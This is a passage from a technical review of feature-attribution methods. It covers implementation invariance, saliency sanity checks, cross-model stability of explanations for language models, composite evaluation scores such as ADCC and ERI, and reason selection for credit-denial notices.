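Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a more precise requirement, implementation invariance. Two networks $f$ and $f'$ are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, and a method should then give them identical attributions:

$$f(x) = f'(x) \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi(f, x) = \phi(f', x) \text{ for all } x.$$

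Their reason is that attribution is defined as dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, regardless of the model's internal structure. If training can produce two different sets of weights that compute the same function, both should get the same explanation.

Some methods break this rule. Guided backpropagation works backwards through a network as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, a unit that outputs positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Write $r$ for a ReLU and compare two networks:

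$$f = 2r(x_1) + 3r(x_2), \qquad f' = 4r(x_1) - 2r(x_1) + 3r(x_2).$$

The models $f$ and $f'$ compute the same function. At $(1, 1)$, the ordinary gradient and the integrated gradients with a zero baseline are both $(2, 3)$ for each model. Guided backpropagation gives $(2, 3)$ for $f$, but for $f'$ it discards the $-2$ and gives $(4, 3)$. This disagreement is clearly the method's fault, because the top feature changes even though both models give every possible applicant the same score.

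Sundararajan and colleagues make the same complaint about layer-wise relevance propagation and a related method, DeepLift. Both methods replace gradients with ratios of finite changes, and they say the chain rule fails for such ratios. But the two sides of the formula they give to show this are equal, because the middle terms cancel. The chain rule fails only when a unit combines several inputs.

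The lender's models $f = 4x_1$ and $g = 4x_2$ agree for every applicant in the data, but they are different functions. For an applicant with an income of 1 and no savings, $f$ outputs 4 and $g$ outputs 0. Implementation invariance therefore allows a method to give them different attributions.

If "the same predictions" in the Model Assumption means the same output for every possible input, the rule that Jacovi and Goldberg derive from the assumption amounts to implementation invariance, which is a reasonable demand on feature attributions. If it means the same predictions on a test set, correct explanations of $f$ and $g$ violate the rule. Researchers can easily check agreement on a test set, but they can rarely check it for every input to a neural network. However many outputs match, two networks are not equivalent if their outputs differ on a single untested input.

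Some methods do give $f$ and $g$ the same explanation. One version of SHAP fills in missing features only from applicants who match on the known ones, so it never runs the model on inputs outside the data. If the average score over all applicants is zero, it gives $(2, 2)$ for all three of the lender's models. These attributions are stable because they describe what each feature reveals about the prediction, and here income and savings reveal the same thing. An auditor therefore can't use them to find out which feature the model uses.

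*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the general problem as one of statistical identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one of its kind that best answers a chosen set of questions about the model. If the questions are only about real applicants, the explanations $(4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ all answer them perfectly for $f$. Adding a question about the output at $(1, 0)$ leaves only $(4, 0)$. When researchers can't single out one explanation, the paper recommends that they report all the explanations that fit.

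### Stable explanations that ignore the model

An explanation method that ignores the model is perfectly stable across models. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this is a practical concern, because some popular heat maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which does not use the model.

The weight-randomisation test compares the explanation of a trained network with the explanation of the same network after its weights are replaced with random numbers. One version works from the output layer back to the input, randomising more of the network at each step. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should change substantially.

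On several image networks, randomising layers changed the explanations from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but those from guided backpropagation showed no change however much of the network was randomised. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. On a large ImageNet network, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost at once.

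In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation's heat map still highlighted most of the digit in a handwritten zero, so a viewer might have taken it for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. The heat map for a random network may highlight the digit, and a correct heat map for the trained network should too, so the two can match even if the method works.

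They therefore designed tasks in which the correct heat map would look different from a random network's. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the damage. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and plain gradients did no better.

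These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to the model, so it is not equivalent to an edge detector. The evidence is mostly example images rather than measurements, but one clear response is enough to show this. The results don't make the method's stability on ordinary photographs more informative. If random weights leave a heat map unchanged on a task, agreement between two trained networks on that task doesn't show whether they learned the same features. Yona and Greenfeld agree that explanations should depend on the model, but think the random-weights test may be too weak for choosing between methods.

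Sarpong and Commey describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. A method that ignored the model and drew new random scores each time would pass, because its scores would always change.

The result can also depend on how researchers compare the explanations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and compared the maps that SplitLRP produced before and after randomisation. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, but their structural similarity was only about 0.45 to 0.56. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, so we would expect some resemblance.

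The opposite kind of test changes the input but not the model's behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one from Kindermans and colleagues, who add a constant to the input and adjust the model to keep its output the same. Suppose the lender's model is $3x_1 + x_2$, and the lender starts adding 10 to every income it records. The adjusted model is $3(x_1 - 10) + x_2$, and the applicant $(1, 1)$ becomes $(11, 1)$. Gradient × input changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(33, 1)$. Integrated gradients stays at $(3, 1)$ only if the analyst also moves the baseline for income from 0 to 10.

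Randomised networks can also serve as a control in studies of cross-model stability. If the explanations of two trained networks have a rank correlation of 0.8, a researcher can compare the first network's explanations with those of randomised copies of the second. If those correlations are also around 0.8, the agreement probably comes from the image or the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends controls of this kind and notes that 20 random draws are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

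### What to hold fixed

A researcher who finds that two explanations differ can look for the source by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What disagreement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws in the method | model, input, baseline | estimator noise |
| Attribution method | model, input, baseline | the methods define or estimate importance differently |
| Internal wiring | output for every input, method, baseline | a fault in the method |
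| Trained model | data, accuracy, input, method, baseline | different models, if each explanation is accurate for its own |
| Training procedure and sample | task, accuracy, input, method, baseline | the task may allow several solutions |

Different methods can disagree widely about a single model. Rawal and colleagues explained one diabetes prediction with four methods. A high body-mass index counted towards diabetes according to LIME and integrated gradients, but against it according to SHAP. The model was the same each time, so retraining can't have caused the disagreement. If one study used SHAP and another used LIME on a retrained model, a reader could easily blame the retraining.

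A researcher should average out the estimator noise and test each explanation on the model it describes before attributing a disagreement to the models. If both explanations are accurate and still differ, the models differ. If one is inaccurate, the disagreement may come from the explanation method, as Spieker and colleagues suspected for many of their SHAP and LIME explanations.

Two models whose explanations have the same top feature can still respond to that feature differently, so agreement needs the same check. Spieker and colleagues took pairs of such models and shifted the top feature by the same amount in both. The two predictions failed to move in the same direction in 1–2% of cases on the housing data and 14% on the wine data. Some of these failures may be cases where a tree-based model's output didn't move at all.

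Attributing the disagreement to the task requires more evidence, because a single training procedure may produce some good models more often than others. For instance, a study that varied only the order of the training examples would miss some of the disagreement that Apicella and colleagues found between networks with different initial weights. A researcher therefore has to vary both the procedure and the training sample while keeping accuracy about the same.

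New data can show whether the disagreement was due to the original sample. If the lender finds applicants whose incomes and savings differ, $f$ and $g$ will give them different scores, and their repayment records may show that one model is better. If no such applicants exist, the data support a claim about income and savings together, but not about either one alone.

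## Do the distinctions hold for large language models?

A lender's model has fixed inputs, so "income" means the same thing in every explanation and every retrained copy. A large language model takes text of any length, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a feature. One option is to divide the prompt into segments, such as words or sentences, and delete them one at a time.

Another option is to score features inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert this list into a much longer one, in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. People can often recognise what an entry, or feature, responds to, such as praise or legal language. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language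 Models* points out that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different features. A feature from one may have no counterpart in another, so an analyst can't simply compare two models' scores feature by feature.

Studies of cross-model stability usually retrain models on one task, but large language models also differ in who developed them and how. OpenAI and Meta, for example, used different data and training methods for GPT-4o and the Llama models. These models can answer the same test questions, but they may not perform equally well, whereas models in a Rashomon set do.

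### The size of an effect and its direction

An explanation can be right about how strongly a feature affects the output but wrong about whether the feature raises or lowers it. Suppose slightly increasing each of four features in turn changes the output by $(3, 1, -1, -3)$. The scores $(-3, -1, 1, 3)$ have the right sizes but the wrong signs, while $(1, 3, -3, -1)$ have the right signs but rank the sizes in reverse. Infidelity penalises both kinds of error, whereas a test that uses only absolute values misses errors of sign.

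Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested size and direction separately on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sentences from film reviews. An autoencoder split the activations at layer 7 into 32,768 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence was positive, and explained the probe with SHAP. They kept the 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They then steered each feature:

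1. Run a sentence through GPT-2 as far as layer 7 and convert the activations into autoencoder features.
2. Add a set amount to one feature, using a larger amount for features that usually have larger values.
3. Convert the features back into activations and run the remaining layers.
4. Record the change in the model's logit for "wonderful" as the next word minus its logit for "awful".

The comparison run also passed through the autoencoder, with every feature unchanged, so errors in reconstructing the activations did not count as effects. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the recorded changes, using absolute values for size and signed values for direction.

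| Scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, small neural probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |

Of the eight correlations, only the four above 0.25 were still significant after a correction for multiple tests. SHAP therefore seems to predict only the size of an effect, while the probe's weights seem to predict only its direction.

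Much of this contrast probably comes from how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP scores. They averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences and took the background mean $\mu_j$ from 100 others. For a feature with weight $w_j$ in the linear probe and a mean of $\bar{x}_j$ in the 2,000 sentences, this gives

$$\Phi_j = w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j).$$

Both samples were random draws from the same dataset, so $\bar{x}_j$ and $\mu_j$ differ only by chance. If a feature averages 0.31 in the 2,000 sentences and 0.30 in the background, $\Phi_j$ has the same sign as the weight. A background average of 0.32 would reverse the sign. The sign of $\Phi_j$ is therefore close to random, and SHAP had little chance of predicting direction. The size of $\Phi_j$ is more informative, because chance differences tend to be larger for features that vary more.

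The test may have understated how well the weights predict the size of a steering effect. A weight is a slope, but the effect also depends on how far the analyst moves the feature. Multiplying each weight by that distance would have made the test fairer.

SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these scores with the effect of setting each active feature to zero. For the linear probe, the mean correlation with direction was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. They conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. This fits the formula, although a correlation of 0.14 is still weak.

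Another difficulty is that the SHAP scores explain the probe, while steering was applied to GPT-2. A feature may help the probe recognise a positive sentence without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". SHAP is exact for a linear probe with a given background, so its scores can have perfect fidelity to the probe even if the highest-ranked features have little influence on GPT-2. The low correlations are therefore as much evidence about whether the probe is a good stand-in for GPT-2 as they are about SHAP.

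Agreement between attribution methods did not help identify the influential features. For the neural probe, scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Some correlations in the main test were significant, but when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated it on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the 150 individual correlations survived correction. This is weak evidence against the main results, because 20 features are too few to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably.

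Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited, so that they knew what had changed. In one set they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in another they deleted a sentence's only emotional word. SHAP ranked the features whose activations had changed above randomly chosen ones in 79% of comparisons after an insertion, but in only 52% after a deletion, where chance is 50%. They suggest that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. Position could also explain some of the gap, because the added clause always came at the end, next to the token where they read the activations, while the deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

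### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Outsiders can inspect the internal workings of a model only if its developer releases the weights. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked when an explanation of an open model also holds for a closed one. Their main test used BoolQ, a dataset in which a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. Some closed models reveal the probabilities of their likeliest next tokens, which is enough to compute the log-odds of the answer:

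$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}).$$

A segment's attribution is the fall in the log-odds $\ell$ when segment $i$ is deleted from prompt $x$, $\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus i)$. Two models' agreement in predictions is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between their values of $\ell$ across 3,270 prompts. Their agreement in attributions is the $r^2$ between their values of $\Delta\ell_i$ across 27,516 segments, roughly one per sentence.

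These attributions measure influence directly, so they are exact for single deletions. Disagreement therefore can't come from an inaccurate attribution method, which Spieker and colleagues suspected was the cause in their comparison of SHAP and LIME. Each deletion also removes the same segment for both models, so both keep the same amount of text.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Between pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions, and predictions agreed more than attributions in all 55 pairs. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement in attributions fell to 0.17.

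They used two controls to interpret the 0.45. First, they ran every model five times to measure how much agreement noise would allow. The open models gave identical results, and even for the noisiest pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, noise would still have allowed an $r^2$ of about 0.91. Second, they shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role, position and answers to measure how much agreement could arise without the models responding to a segment's content. This left an $r^2$ of 0.175, mostly because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage alone, agreement was 0.40 before shuffling and 0.02 after. Models from different developers therefore respond to some of the same evidence, but much of their disagreement is not due to noise.

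The two values of $r^2$ measure different things, so they don't show that the models agree more about answers than about reasons. Suppose one model's log-odds are 6, 6, 4 and 4 on four true questions and −4, −4, −6 and −6 on four false ones. A second model's are 6, 4, 6 and 4, then −4, −6, −4 and −6. Their $r^2$ is 0.92 over all eight questions but zero within each group of four. The models agree on every answer but not on which answers deserve more confidence. The high overall $r^2$ comes from the gap between true and false questions, which cancels out in attributions because they are differences in log-odds.

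Chlenski and colleagues found this pattern when they divided the questions by the correct answer:

| Questions | $r^2$ for predictions | $r^2$ for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| True, and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| False, and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The last two rows include only correct answers, so the models always agree and the prediction column measures only whether they are confident about the same questions. This restriction also narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. Agreement in predictions is still useful for choosing an open model to study, because pairs of models that agreed more in their predictions also tended to agree more in their attributions (rank correlation 0.94).

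Attention weights were far more stable across models. The median $r^2$ for average attention to each segment was 0.90 among the five open models whose internals Chlenski and colleagues examined. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's signed attributions and 20% of the variation in their size (14% for sentences in the passage). An auditor who inferred from similar attention patterns that two models use the same evidence would often be wrong.

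The distinction between size and direction matters here too. Let $z$ be the model's final internal representation of the prompt, and $v$ the direction along which "true" and "false" differ. If deleting a segment changes $z$ by $\Delta z$, then

$$\Delta\ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta z$ and $v$. For passage sentences, the open models agreed much more on how far a deletion moved the representation (0.60) than on its angle to $v$ (0.14). The distance in an open model also explained 0.43 of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. An open model may therefore help an analyst find the sentences that matter to a closed one, but it is less reliable on which answer each sentence supports.

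Averages also hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, the same sentence was most influential for both Qwen and GPT-4o in 82% of prompts, compared with 47% of the other prompts. The sentence that shared the most words with the question was also the most influential for GPT-4o in 63% of the top third, so word overlap can explain some of the agreement. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these prompts.

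The method works less well where an auditor would need it most. If the correct answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something, there may be no sentence whose deletion changes the answer. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two models shared a top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. The test also requires token probabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their GPT-5 and Claude models.

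### Shared information with little effect on answers

Similar activations do not show that two models use the same information. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict another model's success, with 66% accuracy. Accuracy was 55% with shuffled labels, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%, so the evidence for shared information is modest. Usama and Chang don't explain how they applied a probe to models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions.

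They next removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness, and only 1.5% of the answers changed. But this test used only the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved. If every model attempted all five, 1.5% is about one answer out of 70.

In a relaxed protocol, Usama and Chang used the 224 problems that at least ten of the 14 models had solved. They tested each of eight models on 60 to 100 problems that it had answered correctly. On average, 5.5% of answers changed, from 3% for Qwen 2.5-3B to 7% for three others. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

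The larger sample makes a small effect more credible, but Usama and Chang don't report how many answers change when they remove an equally large random part of the activations, so 5.5% could be well above chance or no different from it. A linear probe for a yes-or-no outcome also has only one direction of weights, so removing it may leave the same information in the thousands of other directions.

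There is also little reason to expect a model to need this information. A probe could predict success from signs that a problem is hard, and a model can solve a problem without estimating its own chance of success. Two models could therefore share all their reasoning and still give the same answers after losing that estimate. The experiment supports only the claim that information can be present in several models without much influence on their answers. To test whether the models share reasons, researchers would have to remove information about the problem's content, such as a quantity in a calculation.

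Usama and Chang found a stronger reason not to rely on similarity when they tested untrained networks. They compared activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same relative positions. The average CKA was 0.86 between networks with random weights and 0.61 between trained ones. High similarity between two language models can therefore come from their common architecture rather than training.

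### Fixing the units before training

Steerling-8B, the language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoids the problem of unmatched features by fixing many of them before training. Its developers, Guide Labs, compiled more than 33,000 named concepts and labelled the training text with them. The model learns to detect these concepts, along with others that have no names, and its output layer adds up their contributions. The logit for the next token $y$ is

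$$\ell_y = \sum_c k_c\,K_c^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Here $k_c$ is the activation of named concept $c$, $K_c$ is the direction the model has learned for it, and $W_y$ contains the output weights for the token. The second sum covers the unnamed concepts in the same way, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the logit that the concepts don't account for. If a cooking concept has an activation of 0.8 and $K_c^\top W_y$ is 2.5 for the token "oven", the concept contributes 2 to that token's logit. Setting the activation to zero at this step lowers the logit by exactly 2.

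For this last step, the attribution has perfect fidelity by design, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced an activation of 0.8. To explain that, Guide Labs apply integrated gradients to the input tokens, with a mask token as the baseline. The model was trained with random tokens hidden behind this mask, so it has learned to handle missing ones. However, integrated gradients also evaluates the model on blends of the mask and the real token, which never occur in training.

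Guide Labs argue that separate training runs would produce different weights but keep the same concept library, baseline and rule for calculating contributions. An analyst could then compare how much the concept "cookery" contributes in two runs, which is impossible if each run has its own unlabelled features.

Scores can be comparable without being similar. The lender's models $4x_1$ and $4x_2$ have the same named features and baseline, but their correct scores rank different features first. Similarly, two copies of Steerling could produce the same sentence while one relied on cookery and the other on household appliances. The shared library would let us see that disagreement but wouldn't prevent it.

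Concepts with the same name may also differ between runs. Guide Labs warn that a variable labelled "sports" could carry information about gender as well, and this extra information could vary. The unnamed concepts have no labels to keep their meanings fixed. After the final stage of training, concepts, including the unnamed ones, accounted for 89% of the total size of the logit contributions.

The paper's four interpretability metrics measure how well a model detects the named concepts, how much named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much of the output passes through concepts, and whether each concept's direction points to suitable words. None of them compares two models. A direct test of stability would be to train several copies with different seeds and compare the named concepts' contributions to the same next token in the same text. Because the contributions are exact at the output layer,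 any differences there would come from the models, not the attribution method.

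## Should the measures be combined, and which matters for which use?

Combining the measures into one score makes attribution methods easier for a developer to compare, and it can also catch trivial explanations that happen to do well on one test. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) makes both arguments for ADCC, a score designed for Grad-CAM and similar heat maps.

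### How ADCC combines three measures

In a common test of such maps, the analyst multiplies the image by the map, so that only the highlighted regions stay bright, and records the percentage fall in the model's confidence. Poppi and colleagues showed that this measure, the average drop, can be misleading. They built Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left corner. It explains nothing, but because it leaves the image almost untouched, its average drop on ImageNet was below 0.4%, compared with more than 5% for every real method.

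ADCC adds two more measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, which is low if the map highlights little of the image. For coherency, the analyst computes a second map from the masked image and correlates it with the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. With all three written as fractions, ADCC is their harmonic mean, after subtracting complexity and drop from 1 so that high values are good:

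$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

A harmonic mean is close to zero whenever one of its components is. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is almost 1. An ordinary average would still give it about 0.67, whereas its ADCC is practically zero. *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on sharpening the internal features of image models, uses ADCC on the grounds that each component captures a different aspect of quality.

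Fake-CAM could also be rejected without a composite, because its deletion area was at least twice as large as any real method's on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested.

ADCC also fails to reject some other trivial maps. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested a map with a value of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, the map's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. In the ADCC formula, the map's coherency is 1 because it never changes, and its complexity is 0.5. If the network still recognises the image at half brightness, the drop is close to 0 and ADCC is about $3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75$. The real methods that Poppi and colleagues tested on ResNet-101 scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

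Domeniconi and colleagues replaced average drop in ADCC with ROAD, which compares the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels, and called the new composite ARCC. The half-brightness map ranks almost all pixels equally, so it gets low ROAD and ARCC scores. On their synthetic images, ARCC tracked the known correct maps better than any other metric, but on FunnyBirds it did not clearly improve on ROAD alone. ARCC still includes complexity and coherency, although *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) had already warned that ADCC inherits their limitations.

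### Equal scores for opposite strengths

Suppose an analyst has put influence, fidelity and cross-model stability on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes their harmonic mean.

| Explanation | Influence | Fidelity | Stability | Harmonic mean | With fidelity counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.60 |

Explanation A describes its model well but would change if the lender retrained it. Explanation B would stay the same but describes the model poorly. Both have a combined score of 0.675, and the analyst can rank either one higher by changing the weights.

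This also happens with real methods. On ResNet-101, Grad-CAM had an ADCC of 0.764 and Grad-CAM++ had 0.763. Grad-CAM's maps were more concise, with a complexity of 0.23 against 0.44, but they reduced the network's confidence by 29%, against 11% for Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ scores higher on an ordinary average of the same components, by 0.81 to 0.77, but Grad-CAM scores higher if each method is judged by its worst component, by 0.71 to 0.56. The ranking therefore depends on how the components are combined, and the data don't determine which way is right.

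Putting the measures on a common scale requires another arbitrary choice. Infidelity, for example, has no upper limit, so someone has to decide how large a gap counts as 0.5, and that decision acts as a weight on the measure. Elangovan and Ting cite LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, as evidence that conflicting metrics produce unreliable rankings. Averaging the metrics would give a single ranking but hide the conflict.

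### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a family of scores for stability alone. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) measures the average distance $\Delta$ between an explanation and the explanations obtained after small changes:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}.$$

ERI has separate versions for noise in the input, redundant features, changes to the model, shifts in the data and successive time steps. An analyst can report them individually or combine them. Of the three measures of explanation quality, ERI covers only stability across models, and only through the version for changes to the model. Sengupta and colleagues define that version both for models retrained with different seeds and for successive checkpoints of one training run, but their main benchmark uses checkpoints. They present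 ERI as a complement to fidelity tests.

The lender's models $4x_1$ and $4x_2$ show why ERI can't replace the measures of causal influence and fidelity. Their correct attributions, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, are 5.66 apart in Euclidean distance, which gives an ERI of 0.15. Reporting $(2, 2)$ for both models would be wrong for each but would give an ERI of 1. ERI also depends on the units, so if the lender expressed the same outputs in thousands, the correct attributions would have an ERI of 0.99.

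Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes gets the top score. In one of their tests, a constant explanation scored 1 for stability over time, but a model built on its top features had no predictive value ($R^2$ of about 0). Gradient × input scored only 0.21 for stability, but its top features gave an $R^2$ of 0.87. They therefore recommend using ERI together with a test of usefulness.

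### Debugging one model

A developer who wants to know why a model makes a particular mistake needs fidelity and influence. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector trained on X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. If a map highlights the cross, the developer can see what to fix, and can confirm that the model relies on the cross by removing it and checking whether the prediction changes.

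Cross-model stability matters less here, because this model has the fault even if another training run would have produced one that doesn't use the cross. Retraining becomes useful after the repair, when the developer can check whether new versions learn the same shortcut.

Developers can also test an attribution method before relying on it. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure from Bastings and colleagues, who plant a shortcut in the training text, such as a word that gives away the label. They verify that the trained model uses the shortcut, then check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. This tests the method against a known answer, but only for the kind of shortcut that the developer thought to plant.

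### Giving reasons for a credit denial

*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, gives US lenders guidance on choosing which reasons to give a rejected applicant. A lender can't leave out a principal reason, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. No particular method of selecting the reasons is required. Lenders may, for example, compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people at or just above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants.

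Shanklin and colleagues used these notices to ask how far a setting can determine the right test of fidelity. They identified two purposes in the law, which are to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions and to give applicants the information they need to improve their records or correct errors. Both purposes require reasons that describe the model that made the decision.

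Their case study is a procedure that Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference among the factors. The method, Baseline Shapley, computes Shapley values with the reference as the baseline.
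4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues illustrated it with simulated credit-card data and a model that rejects anyone whose probability of default is above 0.25. For an applicant with a probability of 0.294, credit age accounted for 59% of the difference and recent credit inquiries for 36%.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that, for notices with a fixed number of reasons, this selection is equivalent to maximising a form of faithfulness correlation. This test switches groups of factors to the reference profile's values and correlates the fall in log-odds with each group's share of the notice's reasons. They examined the choice of reference profile and the treatment of joint effects in this test.

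They argue that the setting justifies a reference tied to the approval standard, preferably close to the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender said no instead of yes, the first method in the official interpretation uses applicants who barely passed, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration uses one with a default probability of only 0.016. The applicant missed the cut-off by 0.22 in log-odds, while the explanation divides a difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. It therefore mostly explains why the applicant is riskier than a very safe customer.

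A reference near the cut-off can be chosen in different ways, and the choice can change the main reason for an applicant's lower standing, even when the model and applicant stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency was the main reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. The main reason became revolving credit use when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

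The setting does not determine how to treat joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
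| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss the causes of a penalty. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

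Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between these rules, and they leave the test's other components for future work. In this example, a notice with four reasons would name every factor and so avoid the problem. That won't work for a model with many more factors, so the lender still has to justify its choice of rule.

Cross-model stability shouldn't determine the content of a notice. Averaging explanations over many models, as DASH does, could produce a reason the lender's own model never used. Instability is still worth knowing about, because it means an equally accurate model might have given the applicant different reasons. Estimator noise is a more direct problem, since an applicant's reasons shouldn't depend on a random seed. Baseline Shapley with one fixed reference avoids this noise if the lender computes every combination of factors.

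### Drawing scientific conclusions

A researcher who wants to know which variables matter for a disease, or for loan defaults in general, needs explanations that recur across models and training samples. Each explanation also has to describe its own model accurately, because a method can make the same mistake for every model. Influence on one model's output is the least informative of the three measures for this purpose, since another good model may not use the same variables. Even perfect scores on all three wouldn't establish a conclusion about the world without assumptions about how the data arose.

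Sometimes a researcher instead needs to know how much a characteristic reveals about default once the rest of the credit record is known, which is what Sudjianto and Burakov measure. Suppose people with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and information about one applicant's revolving credit raises that estimate to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so the measure is $\ln 2.25 = 0.81$. Revolving credit may account for a large share of an applicant's score in a model even if it adds little to what the payment history already reveals.

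This measure can also mislead when features are redundant. If a dataset contains two copies of the same delinquency record, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both get a value of zero. The researcher has to measure the two copies together to find that delinquency matters.

### A procedure for reporting

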